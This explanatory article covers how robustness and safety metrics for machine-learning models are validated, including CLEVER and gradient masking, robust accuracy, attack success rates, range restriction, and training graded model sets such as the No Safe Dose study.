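# Testing safety metrics on models of controlled robustness, and how to train such models

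## What robustness is and how it is measured

In machine learning, robustness is how well a model keeps its correct or safe behaviour when its inputs change within stated limits. An image classifier that recognises a dog may mistake it for another object after an attacker changes every pixel by an amount too small to see. A chatbot that refuses a dangerous request may comply once a user rewords it. Researchers call inputs altered in this way adversarial examples. Measuring how vulnerable a model is to them takes a lot of computation and care, so researchers have looked for numbers that are quick to compute and should rise and fall with robustness. These are called robustness metrics, or safety metrics when the concern is safe behaviour, and they need to be checked before anyone relies on them.

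*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, January 2018) proposed CLEVER, a robustness score that can be computed without running an attack. For a given input, CLEVER takes the gap between the network's output for the predicted class and its output for a rival class, then divides it by an estimate of the fastest rate at which the gap can close as the input moves. If the gap is 10 and closes by at most 5 per unit of distance, the input must move at least 2 units before the gap can close. As evidence for the score, the paper reported that it was consistent with the size of the perturbations that strong attacks found, and that networks trained by defensive distillation, a technique meant to make attacks harder, scored higher.

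Three months later, *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) gave a counterexample. It adds a rounding step in front of a fragile network that snaps each input value to one of about 255 levels. The pictures look the same and the network is about as fragile as before, but its output is now flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps. CLEVER estimates the rate of change from gradients (local slopes) at randomly sampled points. Nearly all of those points land on the flat parts, so the estimated rate is zero and the score comes out as high as it can go.

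In *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), the CLEVER team (Weng, Zhang and colleagues) replied that an evaluator who knows about the rounding step can ignore it when computing gradients. On an ImageNet classifier with a coarse rounding step, the score for the most likely wrong class then fell from 0.142 to 0.102 instead of shooting up. This deals with the staircase but not with Goodfellow's other complaint, that nothing in the score shows when its assumptions fail. The team also listed defensive distillation among the techniques that hide gradients and that attackers can get round, although nine months earlier a higher score for distilled networks had been taken as evidence for CLEVER. Whether it was good evidence depends on how robust those networks really were, which has to be measured without CLEVER.

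### Threat model, budget and robust accuracy

Any measurement of robustness starts from a threat model, which states what an attacker may change, what they may know and what resources they may use. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) define a threat model by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that a claim of robustness without a threat model is either impossible to refute or trivially false, and recommend assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the model and its defences work.

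For images, a threat model usually limits the attacker's capability with a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change to the input it allows. The size of a change is measured in a chosen norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, ℓ2 is the straight-line length of the change, and ℓ1 is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, a common choice is ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞, which lets the attacker move every colour value by up to 8 steps on a 255-step scale.

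Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier f gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right under the worst change within the budget. For n test inputs xᵢ with true labels yᵢ:

$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the classifier is right and 0 when it is wrong, so the minimum is 1 only if no permitted change δ causes an error. At ε = 0 the formula gives clean accuracy, and its value never rises as ε grows.

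The minimum makes this quantity hard to measure. A few hundred random changes are enough to estimate average behaviour, but they reveal little about the worst case. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion. The definition also leaves out partial success. In *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, Olivier and Raj (2023) imagine a defence that removes 99% of the harmful perturbations around every input but still has a robust accuracy of zero, the same as no defence. They propose supplementing robust accuracy with adversarial sparsity, which measures how large a region of the permitted changes an attacker must typically search before finding one that works.

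A more basic objection is that real attackers do not confine themselves to norm balls. Carlini and colleagues accept this but defend the convention, arguing that a model that fails under these small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too, although passing does not guarantee that it will withstand them.

### The distance to the nearest mistake

Robustness can also be expressed as a distance, the size of the smallest change to an input that alters its predicted class. A correctly classified input counts towards robust accuracy at budget ε exactly when that distance is greater than ε, so the distances for a whole test set determine robust accuracy at every budget.

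For a deep network nobody has a formula for this distance. For a linear classifier there is one. Let the classifier compute w·x + b and choose the class by the sign of the result. As Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, prove, the ℓp distance from x to the decision boundary is

$$\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1,$$

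where the norm in the denominator is the dual of the norm that limits the attacker. ℓ∞ and ℓ1 are each other's duals and ℓ2 is its own.

Suppose two classifiers receive the two-feature input x = (3, 2). Classifier A computes 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 3, which is 14. Classifier B uses only the first feature and computes 5x₁ − 2.5, which is 12.5.

| Attacker's norm | Dual norm of A's weights | Distance for A | Distance for B |
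|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 14/7 = 2 | 12.5/5 = 2.5 |
| ℓ2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 14/5 = 2.8 | 12.5/5 = 2.5 |
| ℓ1 | max(3, 4) = 4 | 14/4 = 3.5 | 12.5/5 = 2.5 |

The first row is easy to check by hand, since lowering both features by 2 gives the input (1, 0), where A outputs zero. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives the nearest boundary point for every norm.

At this input, classifier A is more robust than B against an ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacker but less robust against an ℓ∞ attacker. "More robust" is therefore meaningful only for a specified threat model, and a metric that ranks models correctly under one norm can misrank them under another.

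Multiplying all of A's weights and its constant by 10 raises the output from 14 to 140, but every decision and distance stays the same because the denominator also grows tenfold. A raw output gap therefore indicates robustness only when divided by a slope, which is the reasoning behind CLEVER. On a linear model, where the slope is the same everywhere, CLEVER's formula is exact up to the edge of the region it samples. When the slope varies, an evaluator has to estimate its maximum from samples, and that estimate can be wrong.

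Random noise is much less effective at changing a classifier's output than a deliberately chosen change of the same size. Franceschi and colleagues show that for a linear classifier with randomly drawn weights, random noise must typically be larger than the smallest adversarial change by a factor that grows as the square root of the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, that square root is about 55. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a survey by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, describes the same contrast in deep networks, where the decision boundary looks far away in most random directions but is very close in a few.

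### Attacks bound robust accuracy from above, verifiers from below

An attack is an algorithm that searches for a change to an input, within the budget, that causes the model to make an error. If it finds one, the model is not robust on that input, and anyone can confirm this by running the model on the changed input. An attack can miss a harmful change that exists, so the share of inputs for which it finds none is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

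A verifier tries to prove mathematically that no permitted change to an input alters the classifier's decision. It may fail to find a proof for an input that is robust, so the share of inputs with a proof is a lower bound on the share that are robust. An attack gives an upper bound, so using both can narrow the range for the true value. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked a classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset that had a verified robust accuracy of 93.32% at ε = 0.3 in ℓ∞. The classifier still labelled 93.96% of the test images correctly, so its true robust accuracy is between these two figures.

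Bounds that tight are rare. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that verification was often intractable even for networks of modest size, and practical mainly for networks designed to be verified. A proof also covers only the inputs it was run on. For most models, then, the evidence of robustness comes from attacks, and its value depends on how strong those attacks are.

The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at the original input or at a random point nearby and repeats a single step, which for an ℓ∞ budget is

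$$x^{(k+1)}=P\left(x^{(k)}+\eta\cdot\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^{(k)},y)\right).$$

The loss L is large when the model does badly on the true label y. Each step moves every input value by η in whichever direction raises the loss, and the projection P brings the result back inside the budget. On classifier A, one step with η = ε is the best possible attack. On a deep network, the gradient changes as the input moves, so PGD takes many steps and can still miss the best attack.

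Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to measure robustness without hand-tuning the attacks. It combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses; FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification; and Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients. An input counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. Across 49 published classifiers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, and in 13 cases the drop was more than 10 percentage points. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (July 2026) still called it a popular benchmark.

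Much of that drop comes from gradient masking, in which attacks that follow the gradient fail even though harmful inputs exist, so a model looks more robust than it is. Goodfellow's staircase is an artificial example, but gradient masking can also arise simply because a network's outputs are very large. The network's probability for the correct class is then so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the usual loss to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein showed this by dividing a CIFAR-10 classifier's outputs by a constant, which made PGD start to work without changing any of the classifier's decisions or its true robust accuracy. In their most extreme case, a model classified 89.48% of test images correctly under PGD with the usual loss, but none under the full ensemble.

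To catch this, Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks with and without gradients. An attack that uses gradients has more information and should do better, so if random search beats it, the gradient is being masked. An attack with no limit on perturbation size should always succeed, and if it does not, the attack is faulty. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes measuring the extent of masking directly, which would let evaluators compare networks without designing a new attack for each.

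Many papers instead report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that make a model behave in the forbidden way. For classifiers, the denominator varies: some papers count only inputs that the model originally classified correctly, while others count all inputs. In Croce and Hein's results, one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model (its training data included attacked images) has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy. Its attack success rate is 49.5% (1 − 44.04/87.14) if only the originally correct images are counted, and 56% if all images are counted and every error is treated as a success.

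### The same quantities for language models

The main measure of robustness for language models is the attack success rate. The attacker typically wants an answer that the model should refuse to give, and rewrites the prompt until the model gives it.

An image classifier's output can be checked against the correct label, but a language model's answer has no such label, so a judge has to decide whether it was forbidden. The judge may be a person, a trained classifier or another language model, and its mistakes affect the measured rate of forbidden answers. Suppose that two models give forbidden answers to 10% and 20% of attacks, and that the judge catches 90% of these answers but wrongly flags 5% of acceptable ones. The measured rates are 13.5% and 22%, so the difference shrinks but the order stays the same. Now suppose that the first model often writes long, hedged refusals, and that the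 judge wrongly flags 20% of its acceptable answers. Its measured rate rises to 27%, so it looks worse than the second model even though it is safer.

The other complication is that rewording has no natural ε. Attack effort, measured in attempts, computing time, or hours of skilled work, partly fills that role. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who may try 100 times succeeds with probability 63%. A success rate is therefore incomplete without the effort allowed, just as robust accuracy is incomplete without a budget. The effort needed for a first success is the closest equivalent of the distance to the nearest mistake.

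### The metric and the reference measurement

A test of a safety metric compares the metric with a reference measurement, which is a stronger, more resource-intensive or provable measure of robustness. When CLEVER was tested as a metric, the reference was the perturbation sizes found by strong attacks. The same measurement can be a reference in one study and a metric in another. Accuracy under AutoAttack is a common reference for scores that take little compute, but an evaluator could also test it as a metric against a verifier or a team of human attackers. If the metric and the reference rely on the same gradients, gradient masking can distort both, so they may agree about a model and both be wrong.

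Researchers have proposed metrics of several kinds:

- margin, the gap between the output for the correct class and the output for its closest rival;
- smoothness, how slowly the output changes as the input moves, for instance the size of the gradient (CLEVER combines this with the margin);
- flatness, how little the loss rises when someone disturbs the model's weights, as opposed to its inputs;
- neuron coverage, an idea from software testing: the share of a network's internal units that a set of test inputs activates;
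- benchmark scores, the result on a standard set of altered images or attack prompts, or under a standard attack.

Some of these measures are less directly related to robustness than others. Margin and smoothness appear in the distance formula for a linear classifier, so their connection to robustness is exact in at least that setting. Flatness concerns changes to the model's weights rather than its inputs, and coverage describes the test inputs as much as the model. Benchmark scores measure failures directly, but their fixed prompts or images do not adapt to the model being tested. A standard attack adapts to some extent, but it can still miss failures that other attacks find. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes how RobustBench, a public leaderboard that covered more than 120 defended models that year, lists each model's best known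 robust accuracy beside its AutoAttack result.

Metric and reference usually come in different units, so the common test of agreement is rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 saying how far two measures put the same models in the same order. In Spearman's version one ranks the n models by each measure, takes the difference d between each model's two ranks, and computes, when there are no ties,

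$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Identical orders give 1, exactly reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give values near 0.

Croce and Hein list 25 CIFAR-10 classifiers at ε = 8/255, with the share of images each classifier still gets right under each single attack and under the whole ensemble. A single attack can serve as the low-compute metric and the ensemble as the reference. For the PGD version with the usual loss, the squared rank differences sum to 2,170 and ρ is 0.17. For the version with the scale-invariant loss, they sum to 6 and ρ is 0.998. Both attacks are part of the ensemble, so some agreement is built in, which makes the 0.17 more striking. About a quarter of the 2,170 comes from one classifier with masked gradients, which ranks first under the single attack and last under the ensemble.

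## Why a metric must be tested on models that differ in robustness

People use safety metrics to decide which of two models is more robust, or whether a change in training has made a model more robust. For either purpose, the metric has to rise and fall with robustness. It also has to stay roughly the same when only other properties of the model change, since otherwise a higher score might not mean that the model is more robust.

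An evaluator can check whether a metric tracks robustness by comparing its scores with a reference measurement across a set of models. If every model in the set is fragile, a metric that labels all models fragile will agree with the reference, and the test won't show how it would score a robust model. The set must therefore contain models whose robustness differs by more than the error of the reference measurement. The differences in robustness also must not correlate with other differences between the models, or the metric may be measuring one of those instead.

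### Too little spread hides a good metric

Most ordinarily trained image classifiers have a robust accuracy close to zero at the usual budgets. Robust accuracy cannot go below zero, so it cannot separate a fragile model from a very fragile one (a floor effect). If ten models all score exactly zero, the rank correlation is undefined. If they score between 0% and 2%, the correlation can be calculated but depends largely on chance. With 1,000 test images, the standard error of a robust accuracy of 1% is √(0.01 × 0.99 / 1000), or about 0.3 percentage points, so a gap of 0.3 points between two such models means very little. A smaller budget would raise the scores, but the result would then apply only to that budget.

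A narrow spread in robustness also weakens correlations among models far from the floor. Psychologists who study hiring and admissions tests call this range restriction. A company that hires only people with high test scores never sees how the others would have performed. The scores may predict performance poorly among the people it hired, even if they would predict it well among all applicants. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* recounts that Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge a selection exam by how well it ranks the people it selected. An evaluator who checks a metric only on the top entries of a robustness leaderboard makes the same mistake.

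Hunter, Schmidt and Le (2006), in *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings*, give a formula for the size of the effect. Let r be the correlation between metric and robustness over the full range of models, and let u be the standard deviation of robustness in the restricted set divided by its standard deviation in the full range. The correlation in the restricted set is then

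$$r'=\frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}.$$

If the metric is scaled so that its variance over the full range is 1, robustness accounts for r² of that variance and noise for the remaining 1 − r². Narrowing the spread of robustness to a fraction u of its full value reduces its contribution to r²u² but leaves the noise unchanged. The new correlation is the square root of robustness's share of the new total variance.

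Suppose that robust accuracy has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across all the models of interest, but only 4 points in the set available to an evaluator, so u = 0.2. A metric with r = 0.8 over the full range then has a correlation of 0.16/√0.3856, or about 0.26, in the restricted set. The metric looks almost useless there, even though only the range of models has changed.

The weaker correlation is also much harder to detect. For a two-sided test at the usual 5% significance level, the number of models that gives an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r is approximately

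$$n=\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\operatorname{artanh} r}\right)^2+3.$$

| Spread relative to the full range (u) | Correlation in the set | Models needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 24 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 116 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 448 |

The formula's predictions are close to what is found in real data. *Direct Selection*, a chapter of a statistics textbook, uses the scores of several hundred people who took two American college admissions tests, the SAT and the ACT. The correlation between the tests is 0.66 for everyone. Among people who scored above 1200 on the SAT, for whom u = 0.51, the correlation is 0.43, and the formula predicts 0.41.

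These calculations treat the reference measurement as exact, but in practice it has errors, and small errors matter more when the range is narrow, as the CBU statistics Wiki points out. An error of 2 percentage points hardly matters when the true robust accuracies have a standard deviation of 20 points. When their standard deviation is 4 points, the same error makes up a fifth of the measured variance, which lowers the correlation from 0.26 to 0.23 and raises the number of models needed from 116 to 146.

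An evaluator can also restrict the range of robustness unintentionally. Hunter and colleagues distinguish direct restriction, where someone selects on the variable itself, from indirect restriction, where someone selects on a related variable. Suppose an evaluator, to ensure quality, admits only CIFAR-10 classifiers with a clean accuracy above 93%. This threshold removes many adversarially trained models, which tend to have lower clean accuracy, and so removes much of the spread in robustness.

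Statisticians can invert the formula to estimate r from r'. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* notes that this assumes a straight-line relationship with equal scatter throughout, although corrected correlations are usually less biased than uncorrected ones even when the assumptions fail. The bigger problem here is imprecision. With 20 models and an observed correlation of 0.26, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.21 to 0.63. Correcting both ends for u = 0.2 gives −0.73 to 0.97, so the metric could be excellent or could rank models backwards. The evaluator would learn more from a handful of models with a wider spread in robustness.

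### Two groups are too few

Testing a metric on ten classifiers with standard training and ten with adversarial training gives more spread in robustness, but the two groups also differ in many other ways. Robust accuracy might be near 0% in the standard group and between 40% and 50% in the other. If every adversarially trained classifier has lower clean accuracy than every standard one, then "100% minus clean accuracy" separates the two groups perfectly. So does training time, since adversarial training runs an attack at every step. Neither measures robustness, and stopping a standard model's training early lowers its clean accuracy without making it robust.

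A significance test does not catch the problem. If a score had nothing to do with the groups, the chance that all ten adversarially trained models would score above all ten standard ones is 1 in 184,756. The test correctly rules out chance, because the groups do differ in clean accuracy, but it does not show which of their many differences the score reflects.

Rank correlation over the whole set is also misleading. If a score separates the groups perfectly but orders the models inside each group at random, its Spearman correlation with robust accuracy is 0.75 on average. If it orders the models inside each group exactly backwards, the correlation is still 0.50. An evaluator who sees only that number might call the metric moderately good, but would always pick the worse model when using it to choose between two adversarially trained ones.

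Leaving out the middle of the range also inflates the correlation, which is the opposite of the effect of range restriction. In one case in *Direct Selection*, keeping only the two ends raises the standard deviation by 26%. By Hunter and colleagues' formula, that increase would raise a correlation of 0.50 over the full range to 0.59.

Adding robustness levels makes the test harder to pass by luck. A score unrelated to robustness has a 1 in 2 chance of ordering two levels correctly, but only a 1 in 120 chance of ordering five. Intermediate levels can also reveal a metric that flattens out or reverses between the extremes. Clean accuracy may still order all five levels correctly, because it may fall a little at each step as training becomes more adversarial, so adding levels does not solve that problem.

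### Changing one training setting at a time

Researchers met the same difficulty when they tested measures of how well neural networks generalise. A network's generalisation gap is its error rate on new data minus its error rate on the training data. A complexity measure is a number, computed without the new data, that should be larger for networks with a larger gap. Testing a complexity measure is like testing a safety metric, with the measured gap as the reference.

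*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) trained 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of seven settings with three values each: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. It compared each measure with the generalisation gap using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. A pair of models counts as +1 if the measure and the gap rank the two models in the same order and −1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and τ is the average over all pairs.

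Depth had a strong effect on the gap in these networks, so any measure that correlates with depth gets a high τ. Jiang and colleagues considered a hypothetical measure that ranks networks by depth and orders networks of equal depth at random. It would score τ = 0.362. The path norm, a serious candidate from generalisation theory, scored 0.373.

Their remedy is the granulated Kendall coefficient, which compares only models that differ in a single setting. For setting i, they sort the models into groups that are identical except for that setting, compute τ inside each group, and average over the mᵢ groups. They then average the results over all n settings:

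$$\psi_i=\frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{g=1}^{m_i}\tau_g,\qquad \Psi=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\psi_i.$$

*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) gives an example in which the learning rate has two values and the other settings have four combinations, making four pairs of models, each pair differing only in learning rate. If a measure orders three pairs correctly and one wrongly, ψ for the learning rate is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5.

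The imaginary depth measure and the path norm looked equally good on the pooled models, but the path norm gets a Ψ of 0.311. The depth measure gets only 0.11, because it is no better than chance for the six other settings.

Comparing models that differ in only one setting brings back range restriction, because such models tend to have similar gaps. Jiang and colleagues measured this effect by adding a little random noise to the true gap and treating the result as a measure. This near-perfect measure scored 0.714 on the pooled models but only 0.487 on Ψ, so a Ψ of 0.5 can be an excellent result. One of the flatness measures, which scales the disturbance of each weight to that weight's size, reached a Ψ of 0.516.

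The method also leaves one kind of confounding in place. Although it holds the other settings fixed, the setting that changes may affect the measure and the gap separately, so the two can agree within every group even if neither explains the other. Jiang and colleagues warn about this for studies that vary only one or two settings, and call their own coefficient a small step towards finding causes. Varying several settings helps because such a coincidence is less likely to hold for all of them.

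Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, object to averaging a measure's error across comparisons. A measure that is always right in nine comparisons and always wrong in the tenth has an average error of only 10%, but a theory that gets the effect of one setting backwards is missing something. They tested 24 measures on pairs of configurations that differed in one setting, with ten training runs for each configuration, and looked at the worst result as well as the average. Every measure had at least one comparison in which it predicted the wrong direction in all the runs.

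They also discarded comparisons in which the gap differed by less than the measurement noise. Only 328 of 4,000 comparisons of network width remained, because all the networks were so large that changing their width barely affected the gap. Without this filter, more than 90% of the width comparisons would have tested whether the measures could predict noise.

The same measure can be best both on average and in the worst case. *Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) applied both criteria on medical images. Flatness measures that account for the size of the weights did well on both, though many measures failed completely in at least one comparison. The worst case probably deserves more weight for a safety metric than it does in the study of generalisation, because developers who train models to score well may unintentionally end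 up in the settings where the score rises but robustness does not.

### Assigning the level, then measuring it

An evaluator can separate the effect of robustness from other differences between models by choosing a target level of robustness for each training run and keeping the rest of the recipe the same. If the evaluator downloaded 50 public models and measured their robustness, the more robust ones might also use larger networks, have seen more training data or come from groups with more computing power, and any of these could affect the metric. With a fixed recipe, if the metric changes systematically with the target level, the cause is either the change in robustness or a side effect of the method that produced it.

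But the level an evaluator assigns is only a training setting, and the resulting model may be more or less robust than intended. In *No Safe Dose*, for example, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same text-to-image model several times on about 8 million images, changing only the dose, the share of training images that were unsafe (such as violent or sexual ones). Each model then generated 1,000 images from harmless prompts and 9,000 from adversarial ones, and the LlavaGuard classifier labeled each image as safe or unsafe. About 1% of the images from harmless prompts were unsafe at every dose, but the dose did affect how the models behaved under attack. The trained models are therefore a graded set in the sense that matters for a safety metric.

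They also repeated the experiment after fine-tuning the models on a small set of attractive, safe images, and after replacing the text encoder (which turns a prompt into numbers) with SafeCLIP, an encoder trained to ignore unsafe concepts. The table gives the share of generated images that LlavaGuard classified as unsafe.

| Dose | Standard encoder | Standard encoder, fine-tuned | SafeCLIP encoder |
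|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% | 9.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% | not trained |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% | not trained |

At a dose of zero, a sixth of the generated images were still unsafe. To check whether their filter had missed unsafe training images, Friedrich and colleagues kept only those that four classifiers all classified as safe, and the rate fell only to 13.6%. The dose is also a poor guide to how far apart the levels are in unsafe output, since nearly doubling it from 5% to 9.6% adds less than one percentage point. When models are trained with different recipes, the dose can even rank them in the wrong order. The SafeCLIP model with a dose of 1.2% produced fewer unsafe images than the standard model with a dose of zero.

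When researchers raise a dose in steps and the response rises with it, the case for cause and effect is much stronger than with two groups, because a rival explanation has to account for the whole pattern. Friedrich and colleagues describe the pattern with a Hill curve, a formula for effects that rise and then level off. For a dose of p per cent, the predicted percentage of unsafe images is

$$q(p)=16.6+10.6\cdot\frac{p^{1.16}}{1.2^{1.16}+p^{1.16}}.$$

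The curve rises from 16.6% toward a ceiling of about 27% and is halfway there at a dose of 1.2%. The paper reports that a model with a dose of 9.6%, trained after the other six in the main experiment, produced 26.4% unsafe images, compared with a prediction of 26.3%.

This supports the curve less than it seems to. The seventh model had the same dose, 9.6%, as one of the six earlier models, so the prediction tested whether a result could be repeated more than whether the curve has the right shape. The seven models also cover only four distinct doses, and a curve with four parameters can fit almost any four results that rise and level off. A later run at a dose of 0.6%, which was not part of the fit, is a better test. The curve predicts 19.9% at that dose, and the measured rate was 18.4%. That rate was measured on a subset of prompts where the other doses scored between 0.6 and 1 percentage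 point lower than on the full set. Allowing for that, the curve misses by less than a point, which is close to the sampling error.

Friedrich and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of the share of unsafe images from the effect of their number. They put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a training set of 1 million images instead of 8 million, which raised the share from 1.2% to 9.6%, and unsafe output rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. However, the model also saw each unsafe image more often during training, so share and repetition rose together. The 0.6% run gives some evidence about the effect of repetition, though it is only a single run. Doubling its training time doubled the repetition, and unsafe output stayed within half a point of 18.4%.

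The study's models would be suitable for testing a safety metric, although the study did not use them that way. Between doses of 5% and 9.6%, a metric that tracks unsafe output should barely change, while one that tracks the training data should keep rising. Fine-tuning raised unsafe output by 4 to 9 points without changing the original dose, so it should raise the first metric but not the second.

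### What a graded model set needs

A set of models that can show whether a metric tracks robustness needs:

- Several levels of robustness, further apart than the error of the reference measurement. At least some should lie between the extremes, where a metric could flatten out or reverse.
- More than one way of reaching each level. If all the robust models come from the same training method, a metric may be detecting traces of that method. In *No Safe Dose*, filtering the data and changing the text encoder both reduced unsafe output, and a good metric should register both.
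- Several training runs at each level with different random seeds, so that the evaluator can compare the differences between levels with the differences inside them. Friedrich and colleagues trained two seeds at three doses and got 15.6% and 15.6%, 20.0% and 19.7%, and 25.4% and 25.8%. A separate table with five seeds shows much more variation at a dose of zero, with averages from 14.5% to 19.3%, but its first row and first column contain the same five numbers at both doses, which suggests a copying error.
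- Similar capability at every level. Jiang and colleagues stopped training each network at about the same training loss because the loss alone could otherwise predict the gap, and even the small differences that remained gave a τ of 0.149. Adversarial training often costs clean accuracy, so exact matching may be impossible. The evaluator can then add standard models with deliberately poor clean accuracy and no robustness, which a metric that merely follows accuracy will wrongly score as robust.
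- A reference measurement that does not share the metric's errors or depend on how the models were made. LlavaGuard both sorted the training images and judged the output in *No Safe Dose*, so its agreement with the dose could partly reflect its own quirks. Three other classifiers also judged the output. Across the four, the rate for the zero-dose model ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%, but all of them found more unsafe output at 1.2% and more again at 5%.

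Training models at five robustness levels, with two methods and three seeds, takes 30 runs. Friedrich and colleagues' main experiments took roughly 120 GPU-hours per run, and at that rate the training alone would take about 3,700 GPU-hours.

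## Why ordinary training does not supply the spread

The thousands of trained models already public are poorly suited to testing a metric, although using them would take far less compute than training 30 new ones. Image classifiers with standard training are nearly all equally fragile at the usual perturbation budgets, and the robust ones share many traits besides robustness. Language models vary more, but the safer ones often also differ from the rest in capability, developer and training recipe.

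### Standard classifiers at the floor

The CIFAR-10 leaderboard of RobustBench includes one model with standard training. It classifies 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly, but 0.0% under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm.

Differences that this floor hides can appear at much smaller budgets, since the model's score must fall from 94.78% to zero somewhere between ε = 0 and 8/255. Suppose half of model A's test images have a harmful change within 0.5/255, and half of model B's have one within 1/255. At a budget of 0.75/255, B's robust accuracy is above 50% and A's is below it, even if both score zero at 8/255.

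Budgets this small are impractical for an attacker who has to supply an ordinary image file, because such files store colours in whole steps of 1/255 and cannot record a smaller change.

### Robust models with similar recipes

RobustBench also lists many robust models. The 99 entries in an April 2026 copy of its CIFAR-10 leaderboard have the following robust accuracies, using the lowest known figure for each model.

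| Robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 | Entries |
|---|---|
| Above 50% | 74 |
| 29.35% to 50% | 19 |
| Between 7.4% and 29.35% | 0 |
| 7.4% or less | 6 |

The standard deviation over all 99 entries is 16 percentage points, but the six fragile models contribute more than 60% of the variance. Among the 74 models above 50%, the standard deviation is 5.7 points. Because of this range restriction, a metric with a correlation of 0.80 over the whole list should have a correlation of only about 0.43 among those 74.

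The models were also designed and trained in similar ways. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) reported that the best entries all used variants of adversarial training with PGD, and that every downloadable model was a type of ResNet, a common image-classifier design. The list has since gained a few other designs, but 75 of the 99 entries still use a WideResNet, which is a wider ResNet. Each of the top ten was either trained on at least 20 million synthetic images or built on a model that was. The newest papers on the list date from 2024.

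Clean accuracy is a particularly troublesome confounder. The ten most robust entries average 93.5% clean accuracy, while the ten least robust of those above 50% average 85.2%. A score that copied clean accuracy would therefore look like a reasonable robustness metric among these models. But it would rank the standard model third out of 99, even though no model on the list is less robust.

Confidence causes a similar problem. Croce and colleagues found that most ℓ∞-robust models were underconfident, meaning that the probabilities they assigned to their answers were lower than their accuracy. The standard model was overconfident. A metric based on raw confidence could therefore separate the two kinds of model without measuring how far an input is from the nearest one the model gets wrong.

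RobustBench's admission rules remove some of the hardest test cases for a metric. They exclude classifiers that have zero gradients, use randomness, or run an optimisation on each input. Croce and colleagues chose these rules because such designs often cause gradient masking. The rules make the leaderboard more reliable, but an evaluator who takes models only from RobustBench will not find anything like Goodfellow's staircase, which made CLEVER fail.

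The reference measurement can still be wrong for models that meet the rules. One classifier had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and a longer random search reduced it to 7.40%. Another classifier scores 71.28% under AutoAttack, but 64.20% when attacks built against a related model are added. This 7-point drop is larger than the standard deviation among the 74 most robust models, and it moves the classifier from fifth place to sixteenth.

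### Natural shifts and accuracy on the line

Robustness also matters when there is no attacker. A classifier trained on photographs from one source may be given photographs from another, which is called a natural distribution shift, and its accuracy usually falls. Ordinarily trained models differ in their accuracy on shifted data, but their accuracy on ordinary test data predicts most of this difference.

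To separate the two, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, used a quantity called effective robustness. They first fitted a curve β that predicts a standard model's accuracy on shifted data from its accuracy on ordinary data. The effective robustness of a model f is the difference between its actual and predicted accuracy on the shifted data:

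$$\mathrm{ER}(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{shifted}}(f)-\beta\left(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ordinary}}(f)\right).$$

Suppose standard models with 80% ordinary accuracy typically reach 68% on the shifted data. A model with 80% ordinary accuracy that reaches 73% has an effective robustness of 5 points. Another model that reaches 73% has an effective robustness of zero if standard models with its ordinary accuracy typically reach 73% too.

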